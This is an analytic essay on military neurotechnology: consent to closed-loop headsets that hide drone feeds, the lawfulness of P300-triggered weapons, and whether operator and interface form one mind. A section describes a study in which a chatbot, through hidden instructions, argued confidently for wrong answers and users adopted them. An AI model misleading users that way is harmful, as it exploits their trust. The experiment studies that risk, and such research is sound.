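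*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six epilepsy patients who had an implant that predicted seizures and sent warnings to a handheld device. Four felt more confident or more in control. One of them said the implant "became me" and that she felt she could do anything. Another patient said the device was always beeping and red, that it made her feel she had no control, and that she became depressed.

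That implant estranged one of its users, although it only gave advice and never stimulated the brain. The users interviewed in *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy* had one that stimulates automatically, yet they still felt like themselves, contrary to ethicists' fears about identity. (Medical Xpress' *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self* (2021) reports the researchers' caution that this device lacks functions planned for future ones, such as altering personality or behaviour.) Whether users feel like themselves or feel in control is therefore a poor guide to what a device has done.

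### Endorsement, history and relationships

Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision someone's own. Harry Frankfurt argues that it depends on whether the person endorses the desire that moves him. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) explain this in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* with Frankfurt's example of an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but wishes the desire did not move him to act.

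The man in the headset passes this test. He wants to stop the mortar crew and spare civilians, and on reflection he is glad to have both desires. The test misses the problem because it concerns only his motives, and the headset altered his evidence. We could instead ask whether he would endorse the intervention if he knew about it. He would probably approve of a rule that removes clutter, but he would be appalled that it had removed the bus. By this standard, his consent before the mission covers the rule but not every application of it.

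A further difficulty is that a mood-altering device might change what the operator endorses. If it made him callous, it might also make him content to be callous. Richter notes that it is hard to say whether doctors should seek a patient's consent with the stimulation on or off. For a soldier, asking with it off seems clearly better, since otherwise the device could help produce his approval of it.

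Alfred Mele argues that endorsement isn't enough for responsibility, because the person's history matters too. A good man who is brainwashed into having cruel values may act on them intentionally and approve of them completely, but we would not hold him responsible for what he does. Mele asks whether the values came from a process that bypassed the person's capacity to control his own mental life. He makes an exception for people who arranged the process themselves.

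That exception matters for consent. An operator who chose his headset's rules, knowing what they would do, is an author of even the adjustments he never notices, but one who signed a form for a headset that somebody else had configured arranged very little. Mele's theory also needs extending to cover this second operator, because dimming a feed doesn't give him new values. The relevant history is how he got his evidence, including who selected it and by what rule.

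Derk Pereboom presses a harder objection with four cases. In each, a man named Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons, endorses his motives, and responds to reasons well enough to meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard for responsibility. In the first case, scientists steer his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him rigorously to be selfish, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible when scientists steer him, that no case differs from the next in a relevant way, and that the ordinary man is therefore not responsible either.

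A closed loop resembles the steering in Pereboom's argument, and military training resembles the rigorous upbringing. Anyone who holds soldiers responsible for acting as they were trained must either find a difference between the two or accept that the steered man is responsible too. One plausible difference is that training leaves a soldier with abilities he can later turn against it, as when he refuses an unlawful order, while steering can adjust to his resistance as it arises. Consent would not make the steered man responsible on Pereboom's view, because consenting also has causes beyond the person's control.

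Theories of relational autonomy consider a person's dealings with others instead of treating him as an isolated chooser. *Deep brain stimulation and relational agency* discusses the idea that stimulators are less than fellow agents but more than props, so that users must sometimes "negotiate and collaborate" with them. A patient with an ordinary stimulator can do this to a modest extent by changing the settings within limits set by a clinician. A drone crew can't negotiate with adjustments they don't notice, but they could review a record of them after each mission and ask the engineers to change the threshold. Their consent would then have to be ongoing, and it would mean little in a unit where everyone was afraid to complain.

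### How far consent reaches

A person can consent in advance to adjustments he doesn't notice. Someone with a pacemaker consents once to years of interventions, and since he doesn't deliberate about his heartbeat, nobody thinks the pacemaker makes his decisions.

An operator's consent is weaker when the device affects the capacities he would need to change his mind. In *Correcting the Brain?*, Rainey and Erden (2020) contrast the user of a closed-loop device with a driver, who can turn back if the trip starts to look like a mistake. Somebody sets the user's target state when calibrating the device, and the software keeps enforcing it afterwards. Rainey and Erden worry that this leaves the original decision "sealed off from revision", and that a user might agree in advance to become less responsive to reasons.

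An operator can therefore consent before a mission to unnoticed help with staying awake, provided he knows the likely side effects and can stop it. He can consent to filtering only if he knows what kinds of things the headset may hide and has some way to recover them. He can't consent in advance to a change in how much he cares about the passengers, because the person who agreed would no longer be the one deciding whether to continue.

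Richter favours asking patients before each stimulation but admits that this seems impractical several times a day. To renew the operator's consent each time, the headset in the invented example would have to prompt him 400 times in one shift, and each prompt would add to the overload the headset was meant to relieve.

### An unseen autocorrect

Kamienski compares these interfaces to a phone's autocorrect, which fixes typing errors but sometimes changes the meaning before the writer notices. He accepts that an interface cannot implant goals, so a soldier who uses one still acts intentionally. But the soldier does not know what the software inferred from his brain or how it adjusted his mind, so he may not fully understand why he decided as he did. The interface may also narrow his options while he still feels in control. He argues that informed consent does not solve this problem, because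 a person can agree to use a device without being able to follow its influence from moment to moment.

The usual reply is that coffee, training and display design also shape choices unnoticed. A designer who makes one icon red and another grey influences thousands of decisions in ways few operators could describe. Kamienski answers that people usually feel the effects of caffeine and stimulant drugs but not those of an interface. This distinction does not always hold, since the F-117 pilots could hardly feel their modafinil.

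The reply is right that an unnoticed influence, such as fear or hunger, doesn't by itself make a decision someone else's. But a fixed display stays the same from day to day, so crews can learn its quirks and testers can find its faults. A closed-loop headset changes the display according to signals the operator can't see, and it may show him the feed in training and hide it in combat. The problem is that he can't learn to allow for these changes, and software that rearranged the screen according to his mouse movements would cause the same problem without reading his brain.

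### Following wrong advice

Kamienski supports his argument with an experiment on artificial intelligence that involved no brain interface. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

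In the first study, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong.

Kamienski writes that participants followed incorrect advice nearly 80 percent of the time. That figure (79.8 percent) covers only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, which was about half. They adopted wrong advice on roughly 42 percent of the puzzles where it was available. Many would have given the tempting answer anyway, so the drop in accuracy, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm. If people did as well as usual whenever they ignored the chatbot, this drop amounts to about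 27 extra wrong answers for every 100 consultations.

This is still a large effect, and people didn't notice it. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Receiving more wrong answers did not reliably lower their confidence. In two further studies, neither time pressure nor payment for correct answers with immediate feedback eliminated the pattern. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers.

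Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the machine's answer as one's own without checking it. They distinguish it from automation bias, a term they use for specific errors in responding to automated tools, but the two overlap heavily. Wharton Executive Education (2026), presenting the research to managers, says Shaw and Nave regard AI as a third mode of thinking that now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven brain-teasers can't establish that it has this much influence.

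Results were more mixed in a task closer to weapons work. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short familiarisation course might therefore leave operators worse prepared than a long one.

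The operator in the headset is in one respect worse off than the puzzle-solvers, who had the whole puzzle in front of them and could have worked it out. They followed a wrong prompt, which psychologists call an error of commission. Missing the bus is an error of omission, because nothing prompted the operator to look. Even an operator who checks every recommendation can't check a feed he has forgotten about. The headset also dims feeds when it classifies him as overloaded, which is when he is least likely to wonder what is missing.

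### Notice, logs, limits and an off switch

*Thinking Twice* (2026) lists several safeguards for AI advice from earlier research, including delaying the AI's answer and making people decide before they see it. An operator could mark what he thinks the truck is before the software shows its identification. This would take only a few seconds and show whether he had a view of his own. It wouldn't address filtering, because he would form that view from the filtered screen.

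The simplest protection against filtering is to tell the operator about it. Constant notices would add to his workload, and the experience of Gilbert and colleagues' patient shows how oppressive a device that never stops signalling can be. It would be better to notify him once, just before he decides. The screen would restore every feed within range of the target, or at least list the hidden ones, before the approve button worked.

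Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, proposes that neural devices should detect, signal and stop any unauthorised reading or alteration of the brain. This is a sound defence against hackers, who might one day take control of an implant. But it would not have revealed the bus, because the headset was doing what its owners had authorised.

Logs would let investigators determine what the operator could see. They can't help the passengers, but they can expose a bad rule before it leads to more deaths. They would also tempt commanders, since brain recordings might reveal much more about a soldier than whether he was overloaded. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports that scientists and ethicists fear military access to neural data may outpace the safeguards. By recording the display and the times at which the headset changed it, investigators could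 answer most questions about filtering without storing the operator's EEG.

Limits on what the device may do are stronger than either, because they don't rely on anyone's attention. An air force could let a headset enlarge or highlight a feed but never hide one that shows people near a target. It could also prevent the headset from altering the operator's mood during an attack, and stop the software from learning new rules between tests. These limits would give up some of the benefit, since an overloaded operator would still have a crowded screen.

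An off switch is essential but easy to overrate, because people use one only when they notice a reason to. An operator whom the headset has calmed, or whose screen looks tidy, will not notice one. A colleague with an unfiltered screen should therefore have a switch too, and the full display should return by default unless the operator renews the filter. The operator also has to be able to manage without the headset. If he can supervise five drones only with its help, his commander must be ready to take some of them away when he switches it off.

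## Does a brain signal picked up before awareness count as a decision to fire?

A brain signal detected before awareness is not a decision to fire. It shows that the operator's brain has picked out something he was looking for, and a soldier can notice a target without deciding to shoot it. The operator whose headset hid the bus still had to press the button, but a weapon that fired on his brain's first reaction would remove that step.

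Such a weapon is still a proposal, but the Pentagon has tested its target-detecting half outdoors. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) argues that the complete weapon would be unlawful.

### From a picture to a command

Reactive interfaces for finding targets usually rely on the P300, a small rise in voltage at the scalp. It peaks roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a person sees something rare that matters to the task. The process has five steps:

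1. A screen shows a rapid stream of pictures, most of which contain nothing of interest. Koecke assumes one every 200 to 500 milliseconds, while DARPA's trials used about ten a second.
2. The operator looks for a particular kind of thing, such as a vehicle.
3. When he sees one, his brain produces a P300, which an EEG cap or an implant records.
4. A classifier trained on earlier recordings estimates whether each picture evoked that response.
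5. If the estimate passes a threshold, the computer issues a command.

Koecke imagines a weapon in which the command goes to a machine gun, but the command is normally harmless. *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance* describes how image analysts use the method to sort aerial photographs. The software sets aside the pictures most likely to contain a target, and the analyst looks at those again.

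Neuroscientists disagree about whether the P300 precedes awareness or is part of becoming aware. In several of these experiments, people also pressed a button whenever they saw a target, so they were aware of many of the targets. Whichever view is right, the gun could fire before the operator had time to stop it.

### Hits and false alarms

DARPA started its Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System programme in 2008. A camera on a tripod covered a 120-degree view, software picked out possible targets, and a person in an EEG cap looked through them. DARPA's *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012) reports that the system raised 810 false alarms an hour without the human viewer. With the viewer, it raised five out of 2,304 "target events" an hour and recognised 91 percent of targets. DARPA put the miss rate with existing binoculars,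 cameras and portable radars at 47 percent or more.

Five in 2,304 is about 0.2 percent, but DARPA did not say how many of those events were real targets, so the true false-alarm rate could be higher. The task was also much easier than lawful targeting. *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* used recordings from the programme in which a target was any person or vehicle in a natural setting, so a shepherd would have counted as one.

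Koecke cites a more relevant study from 2017, in which people had to engage someone carrying a gun and spare someone without one. The median error rate was 5 to 12 percent, depending on the set-up.

The decoding is not always quick, either. In a test on video, *Low-Quality Video Target Detection Based on EEG Signal Using Eye Movement Alignment* counted a hit if the command came within a second and a half of the target appearing. Choosing between objects takes far longer than spotting one. In *Target Selection with a Disappearing-Stimulus Mixed-Reality P300 Interface* (2026), six people who used the P300 to select a target needed about two minutes for each selection. They got 18 of 48 selections right, compared with about two expected from guessing.

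Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when targets are rare. *The Analytic Bilinear Discrimination of Single-Trial EEG Signals in Rapid Image Triage* describes an experiment with about 72 targets among more than 4,400 other aerial pictures, each on screen for 150 milliseconds. Take a similar session with 70 targets and 4,500 other pictures, and suppose the system catches 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It will flag 63 targets and 225 other pictures. The share of flags that are false is

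false flags ÷ (false flags + correct flags) = 225 ÷ 288, or 78 percent.

The table repeats the sum with fewer targets and with a false-alarm rate close to DARPA's.

| Targets among 4,500 other pictures | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5% | 63 | 225 | 78% |
| 70 | 0.2% | 63 | 9 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 225 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

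Any of these results would satisfy an analyst, who even in the first row has to recheck only 288 of the 4,570 pictures. A machine gun connected to the same system would open fire 225 times on something that was not a target. Some of those bursts would hit empty ground, but others would probably hit people, because the pictures that most resemble a gunman are pictures of other people.

### Koecke's two modes

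Koecke describes a hypothetical unmanned ground vehicle with a machine gun and an all-round camera. In Mode A, a soldier looks around through the camera, identifies a target, and imagines pressing a button with his right hand. The interface recognises the imagined movement and the gun fires. In Mode B, he watches a rapid stream of pictures from the vehicle, and the gun fires as soon as his brain reacts to a target.

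She asks whether either mode would pass the legal review of new weapons. (She first has to show that the review applies, which she does by arguing that the soldier becomes part of the weapon system.) Her case against Mode B runs as follows:

1. A lawful weapon must allow its user to respect distinction and proportionality in normal use.
2. He can do so only if his intention to hit lawful targets, and nothing else, leads to that result with reasonable certainty. Koecke treats meaningful human control as shorthand for this ability, since the treaty doesn't mention it.
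3. In Mode B he does not control the "moment of command", when the computer passes on the instruction to fire. He can switch the interface off, but he can't weigh, predict or stop a particular shot.
4. Testing him beforehand does not make up for this.
5. He would therefore have to supervise his own unconscious reactions and be able to cancel them. That is impossible, because the interface acts on them before he knows about them.

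In the fourth step, Koecke argues that testing a soldier in advance cannot justify Mode B. Testers could record his reactions in a simulation and later ask him to judge the same scenes at leisure. Even if the two nearly always agreed, she argues, the duty to take constant care to spare civilians continues throughout an operation, so a test before it begins cannot discharge it. Attackers must also take every feasible precaution, and letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious one. An autonomous weapon might outperform a human, but she thinks a soldier in Mode B could at best match his own performance in Mode A. She also rejects the excuse that combat has become too fast for conscious decisions.

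For the fifth step she uses Kwik's model of control. The soldier can learn how his reactions set off the gun, choose when to use it, and limit how many targets it may shoot. But he can't abort an attack, so the system doesn't meet the model's requirement for a link through which someone can intervene.

Mode A passes because the soldier can hesitate. Koecke uses an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon. He looks hostile, but he has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. In Mode A, the soldier can wait to see where the rifle is pointing. In Mode B, just seeing the rifle may be enough to trigger a shot that kills the man.

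Her argument about testing assumes that a soldier's reactions and his considered judgments lead to at least some different mistakes. If they led to exactly the same ones, making him decide consciously would spare nobody, and the duty of precaution would not require it. The assumption is reasonable because someone who looks for longer has a chance to see the goat. Research on decoders gives a further reason to distrust the tests. *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI* (2025) reports that existing methods work well for one fixed type of target but get significantly worse when the task changes and nobody recalibrates them, so a good record at spotting tanks would be poor evidence of how well a decoder spots gunmen.

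Koecke's verdict that Mode B is unlawful from the outset is too sweeping if it extends beyond the ground vehicle she reviews. If a navy used a reactive interface only against missiles over open water, a sailor's inability to veto one burst would matter much less, as with the Goalkeeper gun. Koecke concedes that some lawyers would apply the duty of precaution to each attack rather than to the weapon itself. On that view, a state could lawfully acquire Mode B but would have to be very careful about where it used it.

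### Does proportionality need words?

A decade earlier, the international lawyer Gregor Noll went further in *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (2014), asking whether anyone operating such a weapon could apply the law at all. He distinguished noticing a thing from recognising its status. A brain may pick out a person in a fifth of a second, but calling that person a combatant means matching him against a set of criteria, and ideally the soldier can explain afterwards how the criteria were met.

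Proportionality is even harder to judge, because someone has to imagine the losses and weigh things that have no common unit. Noll found it hard to see how anyone could do that unconsciously at the necessary speed. He also thought nobody could reduce distinction and proportionality to a script, so armies depend on conversation between commanders and their legal advisers. According to Koecke, Noll argues in the published version of his article that the soldier himself must enter into an "inner dialectic" in language.

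Koecke answers that soldiers under fire don't reason like that either. The Red Cross commentary on the treaty allows a fairly broad margin of judgment and calls proportionality a question of "common sense and good faith". A soldier might make a rough estimate unconsciously, and Koecke objects only that he could not guide, predict or veto the result.

She is right about the battlefield. If the law required soldiers to reason through every shot in words before firing, most of the shots in history that we consider lawful would have been illegal. But a weaker form of Noll's point still holds. A soldier who fires without putting anything into words can usually say later what he saw and why it worried him, and instructors can correct him if his reasons were bad. A P300 gives instructors almost nothing to correct, because it shows only that something in the picture stood out.

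A simpler objection, which neither of them makes, is that even if the soldier's brain did weigh the passengers on a bus against the mortar crew beside it, the interface would not read the result. Its makers trained the classifier to detect whether a target is present, so its output would be the same whether the mortar crew stood alone in a field or next to a school.

### Libet's clock and the late veto

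A defender of Mode B might say that all our decisions begin unconsciously, so the weapon skips only a formality. The usual evidence is an experiment that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. People made a movement whenever they felt like it and reported when they first felt the urge. *The Compass of Commitment* recounts that a slow change in voltage over the brain's motor areas, called the *readiness potential*, began several hundred milliseconds before the movement and also preceded the reported urge.

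Libet's view would give this defender little support. He concluded that voluntary acts start unconsciously but, as Closer to Truth notes, he thought people could still consciously veto them, and Mode B removes that veto.

Critics doubt that the readiness potential marks a decision. Aaron Schurger proposed that brain activity drifts up and down at random and that people move when it crosses a threshold. If so, averaging recordings backwards from the moment of movement will show a build-up, even though the person had not yet decided to move when it began. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, tested this by adding a comparison that earlier studies had lacked. Fifteen people watched a slideshow in which they sometimes pressed a button to move on and sometimes waited for the picture to change by itself. The build-up appeared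 before the presses, but a classifier could not reliably predict a press until about a tenth of a second beforehand. *Tuning into the brain* (2025) suggests that the readiness potential may in some experiments prompt people to report an intention without causing the act.

Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) measured how late a person can still cancel a movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment as a duel. Ten people won a point if they pressed a floor button while a light was green and lost one if they pressed it after the light had turned red. A computer trained to recognise each person's readiness potential was programmed to turn the light red just before they moved. When the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active, people could cancel the movement completely.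 When it turned red later than that, they started to move but sometimes stopped before reaching the button.

People can prepare to act and then not act. Blankertz and colleagues concluded that nobody should use brain signals picked up before awareness to trigger critical actions, because the user loses the chance to reconsider.

These experiments support Koecke's emphasis on the veto only indirectly, because the readiness potential comes before a movement that a person chooses to make, whereas the P300 is a response to a picture. Pressing a button for no particular reason is also quite different from judging a target. The experiments bear more directly on Mode A, which an engineer could speed up by making the gun fire on the soldier's preparation to act instead of on the imagined press. Blankertz and colleagues describe a similar idea for cars, in which brain and muscle signals reveal that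 a driver is about to brake. They estimate that this would save 130 milliseconds, or less than four metres at 100 kilometres an hour, and warn that the driver might still decide to swerve instead. Such a gun would fire some shots that the soldier was about to call off, so Mode A would have the same defect as Mode B.

It seems unlikely that a soldier could learn to control the reaction itself, though Koecke writes of his duty to control "the trigger in his mind". Maoz, in *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*, reports that people with electrodes in the motor cortex had only a limited ability to control its activity, even when doing so would have given them an advantage.

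### The marksman's reflex

A well-trained marksman may also fire before he has had time to think. If we accept his shot as his own, rejecting Mode B may seem arbitrary.

The difference is partly one of degree. The marksman has to move a finger, which leaves a little time to stop. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* found that people can halt a movement even after it has begun, if the force has not passed a certain point. These few tenths of a second are of limited use, because they are enough to react to a red light but hardly enough to work out why a man is holding a rifle.

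Training doesn't clearly separate the marksman's reaction from the operator's P300 either. The marksman's instructors trained him to shoot at some things and not others, and he can prepare himself differently before entering a house full of families. The operator's P300 also depends on what he has orders to look for. Both reactions therefore respond to some reasons, and both men chose beforehand to put themselves in a position to react.

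The marksman can see a target and choose not to shoot. He might recognise an enemy soldier but hold fire because the man is dropping his weapon, or because a child is standing behind him. In Mode B, recognising the enemy fires the gun, so the operator can't look for targets without shooting the ones he finds. The better he is at spotting them, the less choice he has. This difference in kind would remain even if the interface were slower than the marksman's finger.

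The marksman's reflex therefore does not excuse every shooting. Soldiers rely on such reflexes mostly at close range and in self-defence. Someone who trained himself to shoot at every human shape and then went into a crowded market would have given up the same choice as the operator in Mode B, and we would blame him for it.

### Would a delay and a veto rescue Mode B?

Suppose the vehicle waited after each reaction, showed the soldier the picture again, and fired after three seconds unless he cancelled. He could then abort an attack, as Koecke's test requires.

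Much depends on the length of the delay. The 200 milliseconds in Schultze-Kraft's duel can't be used as a guide, because the players only had to obey a light, while the soldier has to decide whether the man is a lawful target and who else is nearby. If he can't do that in three seconds, he is no better off than the person who fires whenever a computer prompts him.

The number of false alarms matters too. In the first row of the table, the system flags 288 pictures in a little over eleven minutes of viewing. At three seconds each, the second looks would take another fourteen minutes, and he would have to cancel 225 times. If he missed one because his attention lapsed, the gun would fire. Automation bias would make this worse. Noll expected a form of it in which a superior who had to review the weapon's choices would hesitate to overrule them, because neuroscience would make them look objective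 and every review would slow the system down.

It would be much safer if the gun fired only after the soldier approved, because a lapse of attention would then lead to a missed target rather than a death. But Mode B would then be image triage followed by Mode A. The brain signal would serve as a suggestion about where to look, and the soldier would make the decision by approving the shot.

Noll concluded that a proper review would remove the speed that makes such weapons attractive. That is true for a single shot, since a three-second delay is far longer than the fraction of a second the interface saves. But his conclusion is too pessimistic for searches of a large area, because the soldier takes a second look at 288 pictures and skips more than four thousand. Armies could therefore keep most of the benefit of fast detection without allowing a detection to trigger a weapon.

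### Conscious commands can misfire too

Koecke finds no legal problem with Mode A, but that conclusion is harder to accept if the interface misreads the soldier. Writing on the Red Cross's law and policy blog in August 2025, Cambridge researcher Anna Gielas sees a problem with every interface that turns brain activity into commands, because a decoder has to interpret the soldier's sometimes ambiguous signals. After an accidental killing, investigators may be unable to tell whether the soldier meant to fire, the device malfunctioned, or the decoder was wrong.

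In one experiment, the software controlling Caspar's robotic hand was right only about 60 percent of the time. Implants are more accurate, but any error in Mode A could fire the gun when the soldier had made no decision. Koecke's test checks whether the soldier can hold back a command. It should also measure how often the weapon acts on commands he never gave. A separate physical switch would be a sensible precaution against such errors.

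Gielas also prefers a different remedy. She notes that a complete ban on military interfaces could hold back treatments for patients, and points to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model for narrower prohibitions. She mentions the option of banning the use of brain interfaces to control weapons directly. That would rule out both Mode A and Mode B, whereas Koecke would allow Mode A.

She is more hopeful about using unconscious signals to restrain a machine. The brain reacts quickly when a person sees a system make a mistake, and experimenters have used this reaction to correct robots. A weapon could pause whenever its supervisor's brain produced such a signal, before he had worked out what was wrong. It would sometimes pause when nothing was wrong, which could endanger troops under attack. If the target were a truck on a road, a false alarm would usually delay the strike by a few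 seconds, which the supervisor could use to look for the bus.

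## Do operator and interface form a single decision-maker?

The operator and interface probably do not form a single decision-maker, at least when the interface chooses what the operator sees. Some philosophers argue that a tool can become part of its user's mind, and a headset could meet some of their conditions. Even if the headset were part of the operator's mind, he would not necessarily control what it does. Courts can hold him responsible for a strike, or excuse him, without deciding whether the headset is part of his mind.

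### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known argument that minds can include tools. Its first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in his imagination in about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen in about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. The paper compares this with a hypothetical future player whose brain implant rotates shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work is part of that player's thinking, it is hard to see why the button's work isn't, since the main difference is whether the rotation happens inside or outside the skull.

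The general rule behind this example is now called the *parity principle*. Under this principle, something in the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking were it done in the head.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he had the same belief before he looked it up, and that part of it was in the notebook. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have believed that instead, although nothing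 in his head would be different.

### The headset and the four conditions

Four features make Otto's case a clear one:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

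Suppose the headset in the 40-second case also displays the software's label for the truck, "mortar crew". The table shows how the conditions apply to that label and to the bus on the dimmed feed.

| Condition | The label on the truck | The bus on the dimmed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Constantly available and used | Yes, during a shift | No |
| Easy to access | Yes | No |
| Automatically trusted | Only if he doesn't check it | He has seen nothing to trust |
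| Endorsed in the past | No | No |

Clark and Chalmers require only that the information be available when Otto needs it, so he can shower without his notebook, and the operator can sometimes take off the headset. The dimmed feed fails this condition because the headset withdraws it just when the operator needs it. Slow access is also acceptable, as it is for someone with a poor memory, but the operator has no reason to search for a bus he doesn't know about.

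The label clearly fails the condition of past endorsement. Otto wrote the address down himself, but the operator had never seen this truck and had at most accepted the software in general. Clark and Chalmers had doubts about this condition, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memories. Clark's *Memento's Revenge* lists only the other three conditions. The headset qualifies more easily if past endorsement isn't required, but then an engineer or a hacker could give the operator new beliefs by editing a file.

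Even if the headset was part of the operator's mind, the extended mind thesis does not imply that he knew about the bus once the headset had received the video, because he could not easily retrieve the information. A prosecutor therefore could not use the thesis to deny him a defence of mistake. The case would be harder if a warning had been in plain view but he had not yet read it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether a person believes what is on the page in front of him before he reads it, and leave the question open.

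### Coupled to a mind or part of it?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke that a pencil thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They call this mistake the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. Two things can interact closely without one being part of the other. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but is not part of the muscle.

They also propose that thinking must involve *non-derived content*, meaning that does not depend on social convention. The words "mortar crew" on a screen mean what they do because English speakers use them that way, but a thought about a mortar crew does not depend on such an agreement. They acknowledge, however, that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

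Clark answers that a notebook can't think by itself, but neither can a neuron. On his view, what matters is the role the stored information plays in guiding what a person does. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words. We would call this memory, even though the words get their meaning from convention.

That is a fair reply to the charge that he mistakes connection for membership. But if the role is what matters, the headset fills it poorly. A person who isn't attending to the bus may still look up when something moves suddenly or when he feels uneasy. The headset dims the feed because of the operator's estimated workload and would keep it dim whatever appeared on the road, so it lacks the part of human attention that might have saved the passengers.

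Another objection is that, on this view, the mind would spread without limit. If the headset is part of the operator's mind, the target database behind it might be too, and perhaps also the analyst who updated it last week. Clark and Chalmers accept some of this. They think one partner in a very interdependent couple could store some of the other's beliefs, and a waiter could store a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. They doubt that the whole Internet would normally qualify. Their conditions can be met to different degrees, so some cases may have no definite answer. Philosophers can accept this vagueness, but it makes it hard for an investigator to establish who or what the suspect is.

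Many philosophers therefore prefer a weaker view, *embedded cognition*, in which tools support thinking without being part of it. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that supporters of this view deny that pieces of the environment are literally parts of a mind. In *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, Erler and Müller (2025) describe a similar distinction between tools and true enhancements. On this account, a calculator doesn't make anyone better at arithmetic, because it does the arithmetic for them.

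Both views predict that the operator will do worse if someone takes his headset away, so his scores can't show which view is correct. The embedded view is safer for an air force to adopt because it distinguishes an improvement in the operator's performance from a machine taking over something he used to do, which the extended view tends to conflate.

### Brain interfaces as extensions of the mind

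In 2008 Andrew Fenton and Sheri Alpert applied the thesis to people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. They argued that a brain-computer interface properly integrated with its user extends that person's cognition, and so could change who they are as well as help them communicate.

Heersmink disagreed in *Epistemological and Phenomenological Issues in the use of Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He considered trust, reliance and accessibility essential, and thought the interfaces of the time were too poor to meet these conditions. Most worked only in laboratories, required a lot of training and concentration, offered few commands, and moved things slowly and clumsily. A user who has to concentrate on the device does not experience it as part of himself. Heersmink therefore called these interfaces a "weak or metaphorical extension" of the nervous system.

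Some of those defects were temporary. The paralysed man in Serino's experiments, for example, nearly always felt in control when his implant worked properly. Heersmink's more lasting objection, in *Embodied tools, cognitive tools and brain-computer interfaces* (2013), is that these devices don't play the kind of role characteristic of cognition. This seems right for an interface that only carries out commands. A robotic arm that moves when its user thinks of moving it is more like a limb than a memory. The objection is weaker against a headset that identifies and ranks targets, because people use their minds for those tasks.

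A post on the BMJ's blogs discusses a woman whose implant let her lead an almost normal life. It suggests that the device may have become part of her self and mind, but adds that a more cautious reader would say only that some of her abilities depended heavily on it.

### What being part of the mind would settle

The thesis seems to imply that if the headset is part of the operator, its choices are his and nothing outside him needs controlling, but that otherwise its influence comes from outside and may undermine his judgment. An air force would find the first conclusion convenient, because the operator and the headset together would count as one officer making a decision.

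Part of a person can reduce his control over a decision, and an outside influence can increase it. Some brain injuries leave people unable to notice things on their left. The injured brain is part of the person, but nobody would say he chose to ignore a bus on that side. A colleague who shouts "there's a bus" is not part of the operator's mind, but the warning can improve his judgment and so give him more control over the strike.

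Clark's own defence of the thesis supports the same conclusion. The philosopher Keith Butler had objected that external tools can't be part of the mind because the brain always has final control over what a person does. Clark replied that most of the brain doesn't have final control either. Long-term memory makes no decisions, but a person without his memories and standing beliefs would hardly have a mind. This is a good reply to Butler, but it means that something can be part of a mind without controlling anything. A person can also lack control over part of his own mind. To show that the operator controls the headset's filtering, an engineer would still have to test whether he can notice and reverse it.

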